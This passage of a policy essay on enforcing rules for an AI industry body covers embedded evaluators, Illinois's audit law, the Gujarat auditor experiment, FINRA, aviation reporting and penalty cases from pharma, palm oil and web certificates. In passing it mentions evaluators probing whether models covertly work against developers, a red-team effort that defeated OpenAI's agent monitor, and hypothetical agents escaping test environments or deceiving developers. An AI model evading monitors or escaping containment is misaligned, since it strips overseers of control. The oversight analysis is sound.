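Outside reviewers have published conclusions critical of the company they reviewed. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. In its May review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few people and badly framed questions. METR could see this only because Anthropic cooperated. Its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

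METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the closest thing so far to an industry-wide inspection. Over those two months, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

### Embedded evaluators

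In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, instead of testing its finished models from outside. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

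Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover.

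These terms are good for finding breaches because METR could in principle compare Anthropic's promises with the company's internal records. The exclusion for legally privileged information is a possible weak point, since a company can bring its lawyers into any awkward discussion early. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. That tier currently includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

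OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
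- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would make it very hard to publish an employee's account of why a manager skipped a test.

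thezvi argued that the access falls well short of an employee's. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. For an industry body, that last gap matters most. Narrow access can still turn up real problems, though. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents after three weeks of trying to defeat it.

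Six people also cannot read everything that a frontier developer produces, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He added that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. The companies choose their own evaluators. The first one Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and the two companies already had a commercial partnership. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

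### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from January 2028 under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identified it as the first state law to require such audits. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

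The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. The developer can forbid note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read everything on its premises, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Much of the audit checks whether the developer followed the safety framework it wrote.

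Within 30 days, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), whose audit provisions match Latham & Watkins' summary of the enacted law, lets the developer make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and requires it to explain them. A dishonest developer could therefore black out the description of a breach and call it a trade secret. But it would have to keep the full report, which the attorney general could presumably demand in a lawsuit.

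A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

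### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Gujarat, a state in western India, had a similar arrangement for industrial pollution. From 1996, heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when taking all the readings at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were apparently skipping readings.

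Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. They took all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions and randomly put 233 of them under new rules. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
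- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

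Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest firms.

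About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Better detection reduced pollution because plants faced penalties. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit.

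The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The paper also gives some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments themselves helped.

Illinois adopted none of the four measures. An AI industry body could copy the central pool most easily, by collecting fees from members and paying auditors itself. Thomas would instead raise the money from companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten the body's budget. Random assignment would be harder because it requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to combine knowledge of frontier models, audit experience and independence. SAFA's plan to accredit auditors might increase their number, but it would take time.

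Repeat checks would suit some AI audits better than others. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, much as a second laboratory can sample emissions from the same chimney. Judgements about whether a company's safeguards are adequate are harder to repeat, and two competent, honest auditors might disagree.

### When refusing to answer is the offence

Auditors and investigators also need a way to deal with companies that withhold records. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to produce evidence, so it relies on Rule 8210, which requires brokerage firms and the people who work for them to provide records and testimony when FINRA's staff ask. The SEC explained in a 2012 order that failing to do so is itself a violation. According to Gray Reed's *Mr. Worldwide*, a refusal or an incomplete or untruthful answer can lead to a firm being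 expelled or an individual being barred from working in a covered role at any member company.

If FINRA suspects a broker of forging a client's signature and he refuses to hand over his emails, it can bar him for the refusal without proving the forgery. If FINRA could punish only the forgery, a guilty broker would do best to refuse to cooperate.

The rule also covers people who have left the industry but remain under FINRA's jurisdiction, and FINRA's *Compliance With Information and Testimony Requests* (2025) reminds people that they must answer wherever in the world they are. FINRA seems to use the rule often. *What is FINRA Rule 8210* (Clarke, 2024) claims that violations of it led to more bars between 2020 and 2022 than violations of any other rule. The article appeared on the website of a company that sells compliance services, and the count presumably includes people who were leaving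 the industry anyway and didn't bother to reply.

An AI body could write a similar duty into its membership contract and treat a refusal as a breach by the company. It would have much less power over individuals, because an AI engineer, unlike a broker who must register with FINRA, needs no licence to work and could ignore a request after changing jobs. The body should also limit what it collects. Investigators should inspect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) at the company, because copying them onto the body's computers would give thieves a second place to steal them from.

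### Punishment and candour

Rule 8210 helps when investigators already know what to ask about. They often won't know about a near miss, such as an AI agent that broke out of its test environment but did no damage. They depend on someone volunteering the information, and people volunteer less when they expect punishment. Under non-punitive reporting, people or companies who report their own errors are not punished for them, within stated limits.

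Aviation has used such rules for decades. In 1975 America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), offered leniency to pilots who reported their mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, though the violation stays on record. By the late 2010s, NASA was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year. No comparable count exists from before the programme, so its effect on reporting is hard to measure.

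Many American airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each employee report and can require retraining instead of a penalty. Employees have to trust the committee, because it knows who made each report.

Air traffic controllers in Denmark used to risk prosecution if they reported their own errors, and journalists could obtain the reports. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory and confidential, and gave immunity to controllers who reported within 72 hours. The figures usually quoted are about 15 reports in the year before the change and about 980 in the first year after it. Reports of aircraft passing too close together reportedly rose only to 40 or 50, so most of the new reports probably concerned smaller problems that controllers had previously kept quiet about. The law introduced the duty to report and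 the immunity together, so the increase cannot be attributed to immunity alone.

The NASA arrangement's protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, and a pilot cannot use it to avoid a penalty if the FAA has found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The Danish law excludes accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. Both countries protect only people who report quickly, which makes it harder to delay a report until discovery looks likely.

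### What AI companies and their staff would need

Aviation's results probably apply better to engineers than to companies. A controller who lets two aircraft pass too close gains nothing, whereas a company that skips a test may gain two months on its rivals. An AI body could waive the penalty for a mistake a company reports within a few days, but still require it to fix the problem and disclose any danger to others. The body should not waive penalties for deliberate or repeated breaches, or for a company that conceals part of what happened. Investigators should still be able to use evidence they obtain independently. Otherwise, a company could make its worst records unusable by reporting them first.

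Confidentiality would be harder to achieve than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who made the report. In a body with three members, the other two could often guess which company an anonymous report concerned. The body could at least follow NASA's example and give the reports to an office that has no part in discipline.

Australia is considering something similar. In November 2026 its government announced plans for a law that would require frontier developers to report incidents quickly. The announcement did not mention limits on how regulators could use a company's voluntary disclosures against it, which a parliamentary committee had recommended. However, the government accepted a separate recommendation to explore such protections, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

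Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but defines them narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in by an AI agent that injured nobody might not have to be reported unless the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An industry body could collect reports of near misses that the law doesn't cover.

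Leniency for a company does not protect the employee who reports it. Illinois bars retaliation against staff responsible for managing these risks if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The May amendment protects disclosures to state and federal authorities and to certain people within the company, but it does not list industry bodies or embedded evaluators. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the final bill also extended the state's general whistleblower law to good-faith reports of violations. It is unclear whether that would cover a report to a private body.

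OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said all three had violated its policies on sensitive information (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right. One of the three said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear could reduce reporting even if the dismissals were justified.

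Members of an AI industry body could agree in advance what staff may tell its investigators and accredited auditors, and waive confidentiality agreements for those disclosures. Staff would still have no right to hand over model weights or customers' data. The body could treat retaliation as a separate breach and penalize a company for firing someone over a report, even if the report was an honest mistake.

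## Penalties on member companies

Suppose investigators confirm that the developer in the earlier example let its engineers use an untested model for six weeks. The industry body must then choose an organisational penalty, which falls on the company as a whole. The options below run roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Penalty | What it costs the company | What the body needs to impose it |
|---|---|---|
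| Private warning | Some staff time and a mark on its record | A confirmed finding, and files it can consult if the company offends again |
| Corrective plan | Engineers' time, and perhaps slower launches from then on | The right to approve the plan and check that the company carries it out |
| Extra testing | Testers' fees, computing power and some delay | Qualified testers with access to the model |
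| Published reprimand | Embarrassment, and any customers who care | The right to publish without the company's consent |
| Fine | The sum itself | A contract or statute that allows fines, and a way to collect them |
| Delayed release | Sales during the delay, and possibly the company's lead | Power to hold back a model, or a cloud provider willing to do so |
| Suspension | The benefits of membership for a time, plus whatever outsiders withdraw | Written grounds for suspension, and decision-makers willing to use them |
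| Expulsion | All the benefits of membership | The same, plus enough money to carry on without the company's fees |

The order is only approximate. A frontier developer would barely notice a $10,000 fine, but it might lose customers over a reprimand that reached the newspapers. A three-month delay could harm it more than expulsion from a body that offers its members little.

If a manager at a member company honestly thought a limited trial fell outside a rule, a private warning may be enough. But outsiders cannot tell a body that warns its members privately from one that does nothing. The body could publish the number of warnings it gives each year, although if it has only three members, even a count without names would lead people to guess which company was warned.

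A corrective plan and extra testing deal with the problem itself. The company might have to block its engineers' access to each new model until outsiders have tested it, and the body would check the access logs a few months later. Thomas would use extra testing for models with borderline results and stricter monitoring for repeat offenders. British drug companies face similar measures when they break their industry's marketing code. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) handles complaints under that code, and its Appeal Board can order an audit of a company's procedures, then a second one, and require the company to get its advertising approved before using it. The AI equivalent of that last measure would be to require the body's approval for each of the developer's launches for a year.

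An industry body can publicly reprimand a member only if it can publish without the member's approval. An agreement like METR's with OpenAI, which gave the company approval over what METR published, would let a member block its own reprimand. The body should probably not keep the fines it collects, because staff whose salaries depend on fines have a reason to find breaches that aren't there.

A delay suits this offence unusually well because it takes away the time the company gained by skipping the test. But customers also have to wait, and they stay exposed for longer if the new version fixes a security flaw, so the body would need to exempt such fixes. The company's rivals would also benefit from every week of a delay imposed by their own association. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reported that even a body the industry set up by itself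 would need a law, partly to protect the companies from accusations of collusion.

### The case for starting small

Graduated penalties start small and increase when breaches are more serious or repeated. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities of villagers and farmers who had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. Many of these communities used graduated penalties. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone cutting wood on the common land out of season would demand a little cash and saké. Villagers who kept offending could eventually be ostracized or banished.

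Ostrom argues that most people will follow a rule as long as they believe others do too. A small penalty shows the offender and the neighbours that someone is watching. A heavy penalty on a farmer who took extra water out of desperation during a drought might turn him against the whole arrangement.

AI companies differ from these farmers in ways that weaken the comparison. A developer cannot see inside a rival's data centre the way a farmer can see his neighbour's ditch. It can also resign from an industry body, whereas a farmer cannot move his field, and far more money is at stake. Ostrom also drew this principle from arrangements that had lasted, so her cases show that light first penalties can accompany good compliance, but not that they cause it.

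In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, argued that government regulators should enforce rules through a pyramid of increasingly severe measures. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases end. Above it are warning letters, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally the suspension and loss of a licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to fix the problem, and moves back down once the company cooperates.

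One argument for the pyramid is that it makes the threat of punishment credible. A body that could only expel members would hardly do so over late paperwork, and its members would know they could file late. Another is that punishing a well-meaning company straight away teaches it to hand everything to its lawyers. But Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that persuasion works better when the company knows severe penalties could follow. A voluntary AI body could easily end up able to persuade and warn its members but not to impose those penalties.

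If graduated penalties always start with a warning, every member can break the rules once without punishment. That is tolerable for late paperwork, but not when a company deliberately releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, because the first breach might cause a disaster. The body should therefore start with a heavier penalty when a breach is deliberate or dangerous, and reserve warnings for mistakes and minor lapses.

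### How large the penalty has to be

For a deliberate breach, the body can work out roughly how large a penalty it needs from the earlier condition for removing the temptation to free-ride. Let g be the company's net gain from the breach. With p still the chance that the body finds and punishes it, and F the cost of the penalty, a company that cares only about money is deterred if

p × F ≥ g

The smallest penalty that works is therefore g ÷ p.

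Suppose a developer gains $400 million by skipping a test and the body catches 30% of such breaches. To cancel the expected gain, the penalty has to be at least $400 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.33 billion. If the fine were $1 billion, a company that skipped ten tests would gain $4 billion and pay about $3 billion in fines. If the developer earns $70 million a week from a new model, a delay of about 19 weeks would cost it the same $1.33 billion.

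The fines in current laws and bills are much smaller. Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation would reduce the expected gain by less than $1 million. Under the federal FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day, the violation would have to continue for more than three and a half years before the fines reached $1.33 billion.

Better detection reduces the penalty needed to deter breaches. If the body caught 80% of them, a penalty of $500 million, or about seven weeks' delay, would be enough. Embedded evaluators might therefore deter companies more than a much larger fine would.

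The body would rarely know g, because only the company can estimate what an early launch was worth. But the body can usually find out how many weeks the company saved. If skipping the test saved six weeks and the body catches 30% of breaches, a delay of 20 weeks (6 ÷ 0.3) should remove the gain without anyone estimating its value. This assumes that a week is worth about the same before and after the breach, which may be wrong in a close race.

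In practice, the penalty F also includes lawsuits and lost customers, so the formal penalty could be somewhat smaller. Some of the revenue from a delayed model arrives later and isn't lost, so a delay costs less than it appears to. But managers may underestimate their chance of getting caught, which would call for a larger penalty.

### What a company will put up with before it leaves

A voluntary body has a further problem, because a member can resign instead of accepting a penalty larger than the value of its membership. Let V be that value. Since V is the most that the body can take away, deterrence in a voluntary body requires

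p × V ≥ g

In the invented example, membership would have to be worth about $1.33 billion to the developer to deter the breach. If it were worth $200 million, the body could deter only breaches that gained a company $60 million or less. Even with perfect detection, a company would give up a $200 million membership for a $400 million gain. A deposit that the company forfeits on leaving adds to V, but it would have to exceed $1.1 billion here, and it is hard to imagine a company agreeing to that.

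V is probably low for the Frontier Model Forum, the AI body that exists now. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026. xAI built and sold frontier models without being a member. V could be higher for a body whose members had to explain to customers why they were leaving, particularly if they left during an investigation.

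Companies sometimes leave in the middle of a case. In Britain, a drug company can currently leave the industry's complaints system, run by the PMCPA, without making any commitment about complaints in progress, and the PMCPA has sometimes been unable to recover the cost of its panel's time. In an August consultation, the PMCPA (2026) proposed that companies remain liable for any complaint it received before they gave notice. It hopes to have the new rules in force in early 2027.

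A drug company that leaves still has to obey the law on advertising medicines, and the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, has to consider complaints about it. An AI company that left a voluntary body would often have no equivalent regulator. A rule like the PMCPA's would still be worth copying, since it has no downside and stops a company from escaping a penalty by resigning the day before.

### Why expulsion can defeat its purpose

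Expulsion frees the company from the standard it broke. The developer in the example would no longer have to arrange outside tests, admit the body's auditors or report incidents to the body. The body would then know less about that developer than about its remaining members, despite having more reason to worry about it. Those members would still have to run the tests while competing with a developer that could skip them, so they might want to weaken the standard or leave as well.

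Members can foresee this, so they may not believe a threat of expulsion. The threat is more believable where a company cannot do business outside the body, as with American brokerage firms and FINRA, or where customers abandon an expelled company.

A body can avoid much of the problem by suspending a developer's membership privileges but not its duty to follow the rules. It could take away the developer's vote, committee seats and right to advertise its membership, while still requiring it to submit to tests. The developer would have to agree to this when it joined, and agree not to resign during a suspension. Britain's drug industry has used a version of this arrangement.

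### Novo Nordisk, 2023

In June 2021 someone complained to the PMCPA about a free weight-management course for health professionals. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had sponsored the course, which featured its weight-loss drug Saxenda, and had paid for participants to receive a document that allows health professionals to supply the drug without a separate prescription for each patient. PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Novo Nordisk* (2022) explains that the Appeal Board considered the course a large, disguised promotional campaign and the free document an inducement. The board was also troubled that the company did not seem to recognise what it had done wrong.

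The Appeal Board published its reprimand of Novo Nordisk in December 2022 and referred the company to the board of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the trade association that owns the code. The ABPI's board ordered an audit and, after reading the results, suspended Novo Nordisk for two years in March 2023. The suspension was notable because the head of the company's British business had been the ABPI's president until he stood aside over the affair.

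Novo Nordisk lost its seat on the ABPI's board, its places in working groups and its access to briefings. It still had to follow the code and answer to the PMCPA. The ABPI also required audits in late 2023 and 2024 and a progress report every quarter. It had imposed a sanction this serious only seven times in the previous 40 years. The previous company to receive one was Astellas in 2016, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension*.

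Organisations outside the industry body added to the penalty. The Royal College of Physicians ended its partnership with Novo Nordisk and returned the company's outstanding grants. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) did the same and cancelled the projects that the company was funding (RCGP, 2023). Both colleges already required drug-company partners to comply with the code, so neither had to investigate the case. Novo Nordisk lost standing with doctors who might prescribe its drugs, but it could still sell them, and it launched a newer one, Wegovy, in Britain during the suspension.

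The company regained full membership in March 2025, after audits showed "clear, significant, and sustained improvements", according to the ABPI (2025). This is encouraging, although the ABPI had an interest in showing that its penalty worked. During the suspension, the PMCPA had reprimanded the company again, over a long series of undisclosed payments. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk publicly reprimanded over undisclosed payments* reported that the Appeal Board called the scale of these "extremely serious" but ordered no extra audit, because the suspension already included one that October. Some or all of the payments probably predated the suspension, so they are weak evidence that it failed.

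An AI body could copy the steps and the continuing duties fairly easily. It might not get the same cooperation, because Novo Nordisk knew that a government regulator would take over if it left.

### IOI, 2016

Customers punished IOI Group, a Malaysian palm-oil producer, much more heavily. IOI was a founding member of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), an association of growers, manufacturers and environmental groups that certifies palm oil as sustainable. In April 2015 Aidenvironment, a group based in Amsterdam, complained that three of IOI's Indonesian subsidiaries had illegally cut down rainforest and planted oil palms on peatland, which burns easily once drained. IOI admitted clearing peatland but denied planting oil palms on it, according to The Sun's *Palm plantations shaken by the green body they helped create* (2016).

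The RSPO's complaints panel ruled against IOI on 14 March 2016, and the group's certificates became invalid on 1 April (RSPO, 2016). The suspension covered the entire group, although IOI said the estates in question produced only about 2% of its crude palm oil, as FoodIngredientsFirst's *IOI Group Suspended From RSPO for Violation of Palm Oil Sourcing Standards* (2016) reported. The penalty was therefore probably far larger than anything IOI had gained on those estates. The equivalent for an AI company would be to suspend all its models because it had skipped tests on one.

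Unilever, Nestlé, Mars and Kellogg stopped buying from IOI. *IOI Case Study* (2017), by the campaign coalition Forests & Finance, counted 27 customers that did so. IOI's shares fell by 17.6% from their high for the year to their low in May, according to The Edge Malaysia (2016), though comparing the highest and lowest prices exaggerates the damage. By June, The Sun put the fall since the suspension at 11%, or very roughly $750 million for a company worth about $7 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's still expected operating profit for the year to June to stay broadly stable, partly because it assumed that IOI had stocked up on certified oil beforehand (The Star, *Moody's places IOI Corp on review for downgrade*, 2016).

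On 9 May IOI announced that it had sued the RSPO in Zurich, but it dropped the case on 6 June after criticism from customers and activists. By then IOI had completed a plan to correct the problems, according to IOI (2016). The RSPO lifted the suspension on 8 August, just over four months after it began. It also arranged for independent experts to inspect the plantations and warned that it would reimpose the suspension if they found significant failures (RSPO, 2016).

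IOI clearly took the penalty seriously, but its lasting effect is doubtful. The RSPO had already suspended certification work for the group from April 2011 to February 2013 over a dispute about its estates in Sarawak, according to a broker's note reproduced by the Malaysian Palm Oil Board. That suspension did not prevent the second case. In 2017 Forests & Finance still judged IOI's response insufficient and reported serious violations among its suppliers. Campaigners tend to judge harshly, but the RSPO evidently wanted more proof too.

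Felda Global Ventures, another large Malaysian producer, gave up the certificates of all 58 of its mills after seeing what happened to IOI. It said it wanted to clean up its supply chain before reapplying, which may well be true, but in the meantime the mills were outside the certification scheme. Uncertified producers could still sell to China and India, which bought about 30% of the world's palm-oil imports and did not ask for RSPO certificates. V was therefore high for a producer that sold mainly to European food companies and low for one that sold mainly to China. AI developers probably vary in the same way. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals has more to lose from a suspension than one whose users download a free model.

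### Entrust, 2024

Entrust was an American company that issued digital certificates, which prove to a browser that a website belongs to whoever claims to run it. When a customer visits a bank's site, the browser checks the certificate and shows a warning if the browser's maker does not trust the company that issued it. Certificate companies and browser makers agree on common rules through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. The browser makers, rather than the Forum, punish companies that break these rules, because each browser maker keeps its own list of trusted certificate companies.

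In March 2024 Entrust faced complaints that thousands of its certificates lacked a web link that the rules required. This put no user in obvious danger, but the rules gave certificate companies five days to cancel faulty certificates. Entrust at first kept issuing them and argued against cancelling them, because replacing them would disrupt its customers. In May Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, listed Entrust's recent failures and asked for an explanation and a plan. Entrust's answers in June did not satisfy its critics, some of whom pointed out that it had made similar promises in 2020.

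On 27 June 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing several years of failures and unmet commitments to improve. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. After a short extension, Google's cut-off applied to certificates issued after 11 November. Earlier ones kept working until they expired, so websites had months to find another supplier. Entrust began reselling another company's certificates, and in January 2025 it announced the sale of its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

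This was the harshest result of the three. Entrust could not escape it by resigning from the Forum, because its customers needed certificates that worked in Chrome. Faults were also unusually easy to detect. Browser makers require certificate companies to record their certificates in public logs, where anyone can check them, and to explain their mistakes publicly. This put p close to 1 for a faulty certificate.

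The case provides little evidence about whether such a penalty reforms the offender, since Entrust left the business instead. The penalty presumably made other certificate companies more careful about cancelling faulty certificates on time.

### Who could do the same to an AI company

No company in AI is in quite the same position as the browser makers. Almost everyone who uses the web uses one of a few browsers, and dropping Entrust did the browser makers very little harm because websites could easily buy certificates elsewhere. Google had a possible conflict of interest, since it also issues certificates, but Mozilla and Apple dropped Entrust too.

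Cloud providers come closest to being able to copy Google's cut-off. They could refuse to host a suspended developer's next model but keep running its existing ones, so that a hospital would not lose a system it depends on. The effect on the developer would be much like a delayed release. But Google and xAI could avoid this penalty by serving their models from their own data centres. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and would lose money by refusing its models. If only one provider refused, customers could use another, so several would have to refuse at once, and competition law may limit what they can agree.

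Nvidia sells chips to most frontier developers and could stop supplying one as a penalty, but the chips that developer already owns would keep working, and Google designs its own. Apple and Google could remove an AI company's app from their phone stores, which would hurt a developer with many consumers but have almost no effect on one that sells mainly to businesses.

Large customers look more realistic than either. Like the British medical colleges, they could adopt purchasing policies that allow them to buy new models only from developers in good standing with the body. Thomas's suggestion that federal agencies buy only from compliant developers would commit a very large customer with a single decision, and would cover developers that host their own models. However, a government might refuse to enforce its rule against a company it favoured, or use it against one it disliked. Private buyers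 are harder to influence politically but slower to organise. Food companies dropped IOI partly because activists had spent years connecting their brands with burning forests, whereas few bank customers know which company's model their bank uses.

All these outside enforcers would need a published finding before they could act. Anyone could look up Entrust's faulty certificates, but an internal test that a developer skipped leaves no public trace, so a cloud provider or a bank would learn of it only if the industry body named the company.

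## Penalties on individual staff

A penalty on a company may not affect the person who broke the rule. In the running example, a manager let engineers use an untested model for six weeks. If the industry body delays the company's next release, the manager loses nothing directly, and she may have earned a bonus for the early start. An individual penalty, such as a reprimand, a fine or the loss of a licence, would affect her directly. But only the company signed the membership contract, so the body has no direct authority over her.

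### Ways to reach an employee

The body could license people itself. A manager applying for a licence would agree to follow the body's rules, answer its investigators and accept its penalties. This would work only if the members or a statute required companies to give the job only to licence holders. Similarly, utilities must staff the control desks that run the high-voltage grid with operators certified by NERC, the electricity body.

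Companies could put the same promises into their employment contracts. New staff would probably sign without much objection, but existing staff might refuse or want something in return. The body could enforce the promises itself only if the contract gave it that right. Otherwise it would depend on the employer, which might prefer not to pursue an embarrassing case.

The body could also deal only with its members and require them to discipline their own staff. A company that refused to act against the manager would commit a further breach. A stronger version would bar all members from hiring her for a covered role. Since she never agreed to the body's rules, they would need to give her a chance to defend herself.

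Finally, member companies could require some staff to join a professional society that has a code of ethics and can expel people. The threat of expulsion does little to deter misconduct if they can do the same job without belonging to the society.

### How FINRA disciplines brokers

FINRA combines registration of individuals with duties on firms. A graduate who joins a brokerage firm to sell shares has to pass exams, and the firm has to register her with FINRA on a form that commits her to FINRA's rules. In 2025 FINRA administered more than 322,000 exams, some of them for other regulators, and oversaw about 630,000 registered people at roughly 3,200 firms, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

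A brokerage firm must assign each broker a supervisor and have written procedures for checking the broker's work. FINRA can also penalise a supervisor who ignores obvious warning signs, even one who gained nothing from the broker's misconduct.

Now suppose she borrows money from a client, and the firm finds out and fires her. The firm then has 30 days to tell FINRA why she left. Global Relay's *FINRA modernizes oversight* explains that most FINRA cases against individuals do not involve fraud and come from firms' own reports, often after a dismissal. Resigning would not protect her, because FINRA can still bring a case for about two years after her registration ends.

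FINRA can reprimand, fine, suspend or bar an individual who breaks its rules. Its Rule 8310, *Sanctions for Violation of the Rules*, also allows "any other fitting sanction". Under Rule 8311, *Effect of a Suspension, Revocation, Cancellation, Bar or Other Disqualification*, no member firm may employ a barred person, even as a clerk. A firm that keeps a disqualified person on staff can lose its membership under the by-laws quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA's By-Laws, Article III*. Disqualification may not be permanent, because a firm can ask FINRA for permission to employ the person.

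Some firms have ignored these orders. BCLP's *A Cautionary Tale of a Small Broker-Dealer's and Its Associated Persons' Failure* describes a suspended owner who had a friend run his firm, Dakota, while he placed hundreds of trades from home. Dakota had never cut off his access to its email or trading systems. In another case, a firm let a disqualified man work there while FINRA was considering its application to employ him. FINRA refused the application in May 2017, but its examiners found him still working there in December 2018, according to a decision by FINRA (2021). An AI company that suspended an engineer would have to cut off her access to models and code, and the industry body would have to check the logs.

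FINRA also lists penalties on BrokerCheck, its free public database of brokers' jobs, qualifications, customer disputes and disciplinary records. Clients can look up a broker there before handing over money, and firms can do so before hiring one.

### How often FINRA penalises people

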